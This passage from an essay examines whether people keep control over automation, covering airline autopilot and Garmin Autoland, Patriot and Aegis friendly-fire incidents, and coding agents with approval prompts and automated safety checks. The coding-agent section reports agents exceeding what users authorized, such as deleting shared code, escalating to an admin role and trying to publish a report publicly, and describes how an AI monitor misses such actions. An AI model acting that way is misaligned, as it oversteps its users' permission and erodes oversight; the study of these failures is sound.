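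The union's position shows that pilots as a group want to stay capable of flying the aircraft. The union also opposes letting airlines fly with a single pilot, so its members' jobs are at stake as well as their skills. An individual pilot at the end of a long day has different incentives. If she leaves the autopilot on, she saves effort now and loses only a tiny amount of skill, and she may never face an emergency that requires that skill.

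The kind of practice matters too. The pilots Casner and colleagues surveyed most commonly practice by following a flight director by hand, but this does little for navigation or for recognizing failed instruments, the skills with the worst problems in their study. They recommend practicing these as well, perhaps on a computer-based simulator. They also suggest that crews monitor the automation more actively, although they doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

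### Letting the machine take over

Military pilots have accepted a system that takes the controls away from them. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the fighter dived. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the trainee to recover. The system pulled the F-16 out of the dive, and the trainee survived.

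The system's designers took care to keep it out of the pilot's way. It acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. It therefore takes over almost no decision that a pilot would want to make, since a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented isn't choosing to hit the ground. Intervening earlier might save a few more aircraft, but it would also interrupt low flying that the pilot intended, and pilots might then switch the system off.

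Garmin designed its Autoland system for a similar emergency in small aircraft. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself on the radio, lands and shuts down the engines. It can also switch itself on. Both pilots were conscious during its first real emergency landing, which was not what Garmin had expected.

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's systems began an emergency descent and then flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver. Automatic radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", which the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says was wrong. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reproduces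 a statement in which the company says the pilots decided to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The crew seems to have had more than one chance to keep control. After an emergency descent, Autoland takes over only if it detects no input from the pilots, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The pilots could also have canceled it during the flight. Buffalo River says they left it on because of the clouds, ice and mountains, because they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and because the system was "all-or-nothing".

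If the company's account is right, the pilots used their final authority to let Autoland land the plane. In the 1972 experiment that Bainbridge quotes, people under a heavy workload took over from the computer more often. The King Air's pilots also had a heavy workload, but Autoland could do the whole job. Taking over would have meant flying through icy clouds in oxygen masks while they looked for the fault.

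The pilots may not have known enough to supervise Autoland properly. The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA certified it assuming that the pilots could not fly, which allowed a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems have to meet. The flight manual limited it to emergencies caused by incapacitation. Autoland also cannot abandon a landing and try again, which the manual didn't mention. If another aircraft had blocked the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it and intervene. One of them said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

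The pilots had not spoken publicly about their reasons when The Air Current published its account, and their employer has an interest in presenting what happened as a deliberate choice. The FAA was investigating, and Garmin said it was learning from the event.

Owners have continued to buy the system. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it still had only one recorded activation in a real emergency. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) describes it as nearly standard on turbine aircraft that owners fly themselves. These owners choose the equipment, so nobody is imposing automation on them. Most presumably want it for the day they can't fly, and having it takes no decisions from them while they can. But the King Air's crew could fly, and they had to choose between landing without the system's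 help and giving up even the choice of radio frequency. Pilots might keep more of the decisions in the next emergency if Garmin let them hand over only part of the work.

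## Air defense: who decides when there are seconds to fire

Air-defense crews can't switch to manual control the way an airline pilot can turn off the autopilot, because nobody can aim an interceptor at a ballistic missile by hand. The crews rely on computers to find the missile, track it and guide the interceptor to it, and they may have only seconds to decide whether to fire.

Armed forces have strong reasons to want control over the decision to fire. Officers decide who may fire, at what and when, and they can punish subordinates who fire without permission. Air defense therefore tests whether a strong wish for control keeps humans in the decision loop when they have almost no time to decide.

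### Working out the time

The time a crew has to decide whether to fire depends on how far away the radar detects a threat, how fast the threat flies, and how far away the interceptor has to hit it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a cruise missile 25 km away, because until then the missile was below the horizon. It travels at 300 meters a second, slightly slower than sound, and the ship has to destroy it at least 5 km away. The missile covers those 20 km in 67 seconds. If the equipment needs ten seconds to establish a track and launch, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 meters a second needs five more to travel 5 km, the crew has about 52 seconds to decide.

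The same calculation gives very different answers for other threats. The speeds and distances are round figures, and real ones vary widely.

| Threat | Speed (meters per second) | Detected at | Interceptor must hit it by | Time to decide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow attack drone | 50 | 25 km | 5 km | 385 seconds |
| Cruise missile | 300 | 25 km | 5 km | 52 seconds |
| Supersonic cruise missile | 900 | 25 km | 5 km | 7 seconds |
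| Short-range ballistic missile | 1,500 | 100 km | 15 km | 32 seconds |

These times are for a single missile. If eight ballistic missiles arrive together, one crew handling them all has four seconds for each. A crew that wants time for a second shot after a miss has to fire the first one even sooner.

### What the modes do

The US Army's ground-based Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them. Both can work with more or less human involvement. The table is based on the comparison by Kahn and colleagues. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded signal that friendly equipment answers automatically. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule the crew can turn on.

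| What happens | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides whether each track is friendly or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system labels tracks by speed, location, IFF and similar signs | Automatic identification | IFF and identification doctrines |
| The system picks out threats, and a person must order the launch | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
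| The system launches unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

A person is in the loop for launches under the third setting and on the loop under the fourth. A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Many warships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past the other defenses. It can find, track and fire at a target by itself, or wait for an operator's permission to fire. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. US officials said the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers that distance in just over five seconds.

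A Patriot operator can switch the system to automatic for a ballistic missile. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this as trading control to the computer. But operators follow their superiors' instructions about which mode to use, and by 2002 Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. On a warship, the captain is ultimately responsible for how the crew sets the weapons.

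### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how that changed.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are much easier to misidentify. Early studies found that the software handled unusual situations badly, so when Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance ruled out automatic use.

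In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles flew too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army considered its performance a triumph and came to trust the automatic mode. The Army then gave operators less training and assigned less experienced crews.

The Army switched Patriot to automatic against Scuds because they came so fast, but no enemy forced it to cut training. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the problems of relying on automation and unsuccessfully urged Army officials to be cautious. Twelve years later, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in the next war.

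### The Tornado

On March 22, 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent met the software's criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. On their screen, the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

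The crew had other ways to check, but all failed. The Tornado didn't answer the encrypted IFF signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

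The crew launched in self-defense, as their rules allowed. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice recognizing false alarms.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time the crew had to decide at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough to ask the neighboring battery what it could see. If the British figure is right, the crew shot down the Tornado more because their training taught them not to use the time they had than because they had too little.

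### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's destruction, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each launch. They wanted to regain control and acted within days, during the war.

On April 2, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare to fire. But his batteries were in automatic mode, and he either didn't know or had forgotten that the first available launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own radar, and found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

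Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, in which the Patriot system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In both accounts, a person gave the command that led to the launch, and nobody had established that there was a missile.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

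If Hawley's version is right, the commanders' attempt to regain control contributed to the F/A-18 pilot's death. Patriot's automatic mode had few points where a person could influence it. Commanders who wanted partial control had to improvise with a switch meant for another purpose, and an order that sounded like a precaution had the effect of an order to fire.

### Why trusting the machine made sense, and when it didn't

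US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the 2003 war, according to Hawley. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire.

That share is compatible with a very low error rate. Brookings, citing a Defense Science Board review, reports that in the first 30 days coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. The error rate for aircraft that Patriot tracked was higher, because many flights never came near a battery. But when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a system can identify nearly all the aircraft correctly and still aim a large share of its shots at them.

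Firing at all 11 targets stopped nine missiles and killed three people. Holding fire every time would have saved more lives only if the nine missiles would have killed fewer than three people in total. A crew that knew only these totals, and couldn't tell a real missile from a false one, would have had good reason to fire, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who approves whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

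But all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so the crew had much less reason to trust the anti-radiation missile symbol. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training never covered this. The crew's deference would have been reasonable if their superiors' confidence in Patriot had been well founded.

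Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its setting. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed a launch at a wrongly identified target. That person was in the loop, with formal authority over the launch, but the machine had already determined the outcome.

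US weapons had to remain under "positive human control". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) take this to mean that a person decides whether to shoot by thinking about the situation, not just accepting the system's recommendation. Hawley found that, in practice, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

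The Patriot record is also evidence against part of the argument from reliability. If armed forces are careful with weapons because their lives depend on them, crews should not easily come to trust a faulty one. But the crew that shot down the Tornado fired sooner because they believed they were saving their own lives.

### What became of the reforms

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded most strongly. After the F/A-18 was destroyed, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order did no harm. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

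Formal authority over firing passed from Army crews to the Air Force, whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. The Air Force kept control by accepting a risk that missiles would get through. That risk fell more on the soldiers Patriot was protecting, while the Air Force had more to lose from another mistaken shot because its own pilots were flying overhead.

Later reforms tried to let crews decide without making Patriot useless. The Defense Science Board recommended moving toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. Engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, which *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as a step back from full automation. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly approve each engagement, so returning a launcher to ready no longer sets off a launch. The Army also tested a larger command post, having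 recognized that two people in a van could not manage an air battle alone.

Training changed less. Before a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. His team and the Air Defense School then demonstrated a course in which operators repeatedly practiced hard cases under expert instructors. The course produced good results, and units were allowed to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

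The Army also kept moving people to new jobs before they became experts. According to Hawley, an operator needs several years of full-time work to reach even middling skill. In 2017 he wrote that, in tests, Patriot crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script.

The Army's leaders evidently wanted people to decide, but they paid for little of what people needed to decide well. Adding a switch was much easier than keeping skilled people in the same post for years. An officer can order a new setting once and see that crews use it, while expertise costs money every year and is useful only on the rare day when the machine is wrong.

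### The Navy's approach

The Navy uses Aegis with more suspicion. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to send other aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't answer. It also describes training as never-ending.

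Aegis makes this easier because crews can turn on its automatic rules separately. A crew can have the computer send IFF queries in one area of the sky without also letting it label tracks or fire weapons. Patriot's automatic mode gave commanders fewer such choices.

The same manual requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not give the right reply. Under enough pressure, the Navy's procedure could lead to the same decision as the Army's. A ship also has room for more people than a Patriot van, so training and attitudes explain only part of the difference between the two services.

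### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian fighter descending toward them. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

The crew of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the same time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew expected an attack and reported what they expected to see, although the correct altitude was available to them.

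The Vincennes crew also had more time than the Patriot crews. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes before the missiles hit it, roughly the time the earlier calculation gives for a slow drone. Several people helped identify it, and the captain decided to fire. Judged by who actually decides, humans kept the control they wanted, but the result was far worse than either Patriot accident.

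An automatic setting might not have spared the airliner. In automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever meets the conditions that people have set, and a crew convinced that it was under attack might have set them badly. But the case undermines the assumption that putting a person in the loop makes a mistake less likely, because a skeptical crew can reject good information from a machine as well as bad.

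### The Red Sea, 2024

On the night of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, shooting down one jet and narrowly missing the other. The cruiser had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. The mistake had some basis. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* recounts that the carrier's group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that others were reportedly in the air.

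Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators concluded the shootdown was entirely avoidable. They found that the network sharing tracks between ships and aircraft had been cutting out for weeks. The IFF system had repeatedly failed, and the group had done almost nothing about it. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and the Gettysburg had reached the area only four days earlier.

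The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", according to Janes. Forceful backup means crew members speak up when they think a decision is wrong. This implies that people aboard had a decision to challenge, and the causes the Navy listed do not include a computer firing by itself. But the two missiles left within about a minute, so anyone with doubts had to voice them quickly.

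As in the Tornado case, IFF failed, the people firing had an incomplete picture of the sky, and they expected missiles. The Navy's approach to automation was more skeptical, but that did not protect it from equipment that sailors no longer expected to work.

### Kuwait and the Gulf, 2026

On March 2, 2026, Kuwait time, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during an American campaign against Iran. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

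The downing of three US F-15Es may not have been a failure by an automated ground system. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched all three missiles. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that experts who studied images of the event thought an F/A-18 missile had hit at least one of the jets. Public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. If the reports are right, a pilot probably made the decisions, but investigators have not publicly established what the people and machines each did.

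On December 4, 2026, another American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The US command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. This case also involved aircraft rather than a ground battery.

### Israel and Ukraine

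Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land so that defenders can ignore those heading for open ground. No crew could calculate this by hand during a barrage. Even if a person approves every interception, the software has already selected which rockets that person needs to consider.

Longer distances give commanders more warning. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024 with roughly 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, the drones needed hours to arrive and the ballistic missiles about 12 minutes. Commanders can use that time to clear friendly aircraft from the area and choose the settings for each battery. Most of the human judgment then comes before a battery has a target.

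Ukraine uses Patriot against Russian ballistic missiles, but it increasingly uses small interceptor drones against slow attack drones. Pilots steer many of these interceptors by video, although some can guide themselves at the end of the chase. A person has several minutes to find and follow an attack drone flying at 50 meters a second, so the drone's speed alone doesn't require removing people from the decision loop.

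The number of targets might push humans out of the decision loop. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in one night. If each chase takes 15 minutes and the raid lasts three hours, one pilot can make 12 attempts, and Ukraine would need about 67 pilots, all in the right places, to try once for each target. Content moderation faces similar pressure to automate because there are too many decisions for people to make them all.

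### Deciding before the missile arrives

By about 2020 the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews could choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically used automatic, Brookings reports. So the Army returned some decisions to people after 2003, mainly for targets that usually leave a person time to decide. If Patriot detects an aircraft flying at 250 meters a second at 100 km and has to hit it by 20 km, the crew has almost five minutes to decide, on the assumptions used earlier.

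For ballistic missiles, commanders still decide where to put a battery, what it may fire at, and when to switch it to automatic. Crews can still stop a launch, but they have largely lost the ability to reach their own answer first. A crew with four seconds for each missile can do little more than press a button. The anti-radiation category is more troubling, because the Tornado's crew was killed after the system put their aircraft in it, and typical practice still leaves that category to the machine.

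Commanders' control depends on forecasting correctly. The Army sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified automatic operation. Instead, coalition aircraft soon filled the sky. Commanders could choose the mode throughout, but this did little good because they did not adjust how crews used the system until it had killed two people.

A commander who wants crews to decide about ballistic missiles as well can try to give them more time. If better sensors detected the missile in the earlier example at 200 km instead of 100, the crew would have 98 seconds instead of 32. But if the enemy then bought missiles that flew twice as fast, the crew would have only 37 seconds.

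## Software agents: what users do with the power to approve

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading files, changing code and running commands. Its users can often veto any action, and unlike a Patriot crew, they can take as long as they like to decide, because the agent waits for their answer. No superior takes the veto away either, so the main question is whether users keep exercising it.

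Suppose the programmer asks an agent to make a slow web page load faster. The agent may first propose a plan, which she can accept or reject. Then, before it runs a command that could change something, it shows her the command and waits for her approval, so she is in the loop for that command. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, which puts her on the loop for whatever it does without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval this way by default until August 2026.

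Agents need some kind of check because they sometimes do more than their users intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's records. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of some code. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

When Anthropic wrote that account, users were approving 93% of the agent's requests. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, 13 times the rejection rate for single actions.

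Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. The 97% figure can't establish this, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject plans more often than commands, but they may not be reading plans more closely. A user knows what she wants, so she can easily object to a plan that would redesign a page she likes, while a command to run some tests gives her little to disagree with. Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

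### A test with dangerous commands

Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a software agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the command did no harm.

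The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, which stopped 89% of them. The company reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so readers can calculate how often both stopped a command and how often neither did.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
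|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring both a tester and the check to approve every command would have raised the share stopped in this test only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

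The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than someone paid to complete a session. The reassurance is about people who want control, and these testers had little reason to want it. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Users do stop some dangerous commands in their own work. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorized, and some came from sessions where an employee had refused the action. These cases don't show how many such actions employees approved. But even if people stopped four times as large a share of dangerous commands in their own projects as they did in the experiment, they would stop only about 54%.

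### The automated check becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent no longer waits for the user's approval before most actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. In late October the company began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. Large organizations still had to turn it on themselves, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

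The change moved users from in the loop to on the loop for individual commands, unless they chose to keep approving them. Hill and Gerras expect a similar change in weapons.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a check similar to Anthropic's in the coding tool Cursor, where it is now the default for new users. Like Anthropic, they found that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. With the check in place, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

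Both companies sell coding agents, and an agent is worth more if it can work for hours without supervision. Anthropic reports that customers in its team and enterprise plans who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. If that difference applied to everyone, a programmer who insisted on approving each command would complete a fifth fewer changes than colleagues who used the check. More productive programmers may have adopted the check first, which would explain some of the difference. Still, an employer who believes the figure has a reason to discourage manual approval, even if the programmer wants to keep it.

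Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result with evidence from users doing their own work. But users may choose to approve actions themselves when the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

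The check looks for actions that are dangerous or that go beyond what the user authorized. A user with a veto can also refuse a harmless command because she would rather do something else. Under the new default, she has to express that preference in her instructions or by interrupting.

The check also has to determine what the user has agreed to. An earlier version let through about nine of the 52 real cases (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up old code may not want it to delete her colleagues' copies. Software that answers for her decides how far her permission goes, which she would settle herself if the agent asked her.

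Anthropic said the earlier version was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. In August it still advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

### What experienced users do

Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

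Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message, and a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent of each other, a new user would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions, and an experienced user in about 31%.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt the agent because they approve each step, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

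Two other explanations could account for part of the increase in automatic approval. Anthropic points out that users had to approve each action unless they changed the default, so some may have wanted the agent to be more independent all along and changed the setting once they knew the product. People who disliked delegating to an agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave users who are more willing to delegate than beginners are, even if nobody had changed their mind.

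People's reasons for interrupting suggest they mostly wanted to improve the work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting therefore seems more like rejecting a plan than watching for dangerous commands, though a correction may sometimes prevent harm.

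An interruption helps only if the user is watching and the damage can still be undone. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so a user may return too late to stop the agent from deleting her files.

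### Whether users gave up control or moved it

These figures could mean that users gave up control. They had a veto over every action, used it less and less carefully, and then let software use it for them. The figures could also mean that users shifted their control from commands to plans and interruptions, where they could have more influence.

A later study supports the second interpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and judge whether the person or the agent had made each one. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

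This division makes sense in Aghion and Tirole's terms. The user knows more than the agent about what she wants, so she has good reason to set the goal herself. The agent may know more about how to write the code, and she can defer to it there and still keep her goal in mind.

People who knew more about a task also delegated more of the work. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. This doesn't seem to be because experts had lost the ability to steer, since they were better at recovering when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in a success that the model could verify, such as code passing its tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

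But the planning share counts every decision equally, and an execution decision can matter more than the plan. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use of the agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public website. When asked to set up read-only access to billing information, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped both actions. In either case, a user could have approved a sensible plan without learning that the agent would depart from it.

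The agent also influences which decisions reach the user. The Decoder reports that on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Such questions can direct the user's attention to the decisions that need it, but the user won't get to make choices that the agent fails to identify.

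Users seem to have kept real authority over much of the planning, because they often reject plans, which changes what happens. They have much less authority over single commands. The evidence that control moved from commands to plans is weaker, since users were already rejecting plans when they still had to approve commands. Only the increase in interruptions suggests that users took up one kind of control as they gave up another, and interruptions rose by four percentage points while fully automatic approval rose by more than 20.

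### Programmers at Google

Google DeepMind used a different measure of human involvement, reporting in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but people remained involved.

Users can approve 97% of requests and still be needed for 88% of changes, because a programmer who tells an agent what to build and then approves every command has steered the change. The other 12% of changes apparently needed neither steering nor a contribution from a person.

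The word "needed" also makes the figure weaker evidence about the wish for control. If the AI couldn't finish the work alone, Google's programmers would have stayed involved whether or not they wanted control. The wish for control will be easier to test once the AI can make most changes without help, because any programmers who still steer it will be doing so by choice.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers at Google review this code after AI generates it. The AI-written share was 25% in October 2024. Reviewing finished code lets people reject the result without approving each step, but they have more to read as the share grows, so they could develop the same habits as users who approve commands.

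DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also stressed that humans would keep oversight of the process. DeepMind could keep that promise even if the 88% fell sharply, since people can oversee a process without steering each change.

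Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products or staff, and outsiders often lack the details to check them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined Google's account of a project in which AI agents built an operating system. They found that Google had not clearly stated whether the final run needed people to approve, restart or fix anything. Public collections of real coding sessions, such as SWE-chat, would help. Anthropic used examples from SWE-chat in its own research, and independent researchers could use similar records to study how people respond when an agent goes wrong in their own projects, which the test with paid testers could not measure.

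## Whether law and liability keep people in place

Anthropic took most Claude Code users out of the decision loop for individual commands by changing a default setting. An airline that wants to fly with one pilot can't make that change on its own, because the law requires two. If people stay in the loop mainly where a law requires them, the wish for control explains less of why they stay.

A binding rule can help someone who already wants control, as a trading halt does by making every trader wait. It can also keep a person in the decision loop when those in charge would rather not have one there.

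### The two-pilot rule

European airlines must have two pilots on every jet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, for two hours or more at a time, while the other sleeps (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)). The aim is to carry fewer pilots on long flights, which often need extra ones so that the crew can take turns resting.

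Airbus and Dassault argued that single-pilot flying during cruise would ease pilot shortages and give crews more rest, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Fortune (2022) reported that airlines were also pushing for smaller crews. More than 40 countries asked ICAO to help make single-pilot flying possible, according to FLYING Magazine's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*.

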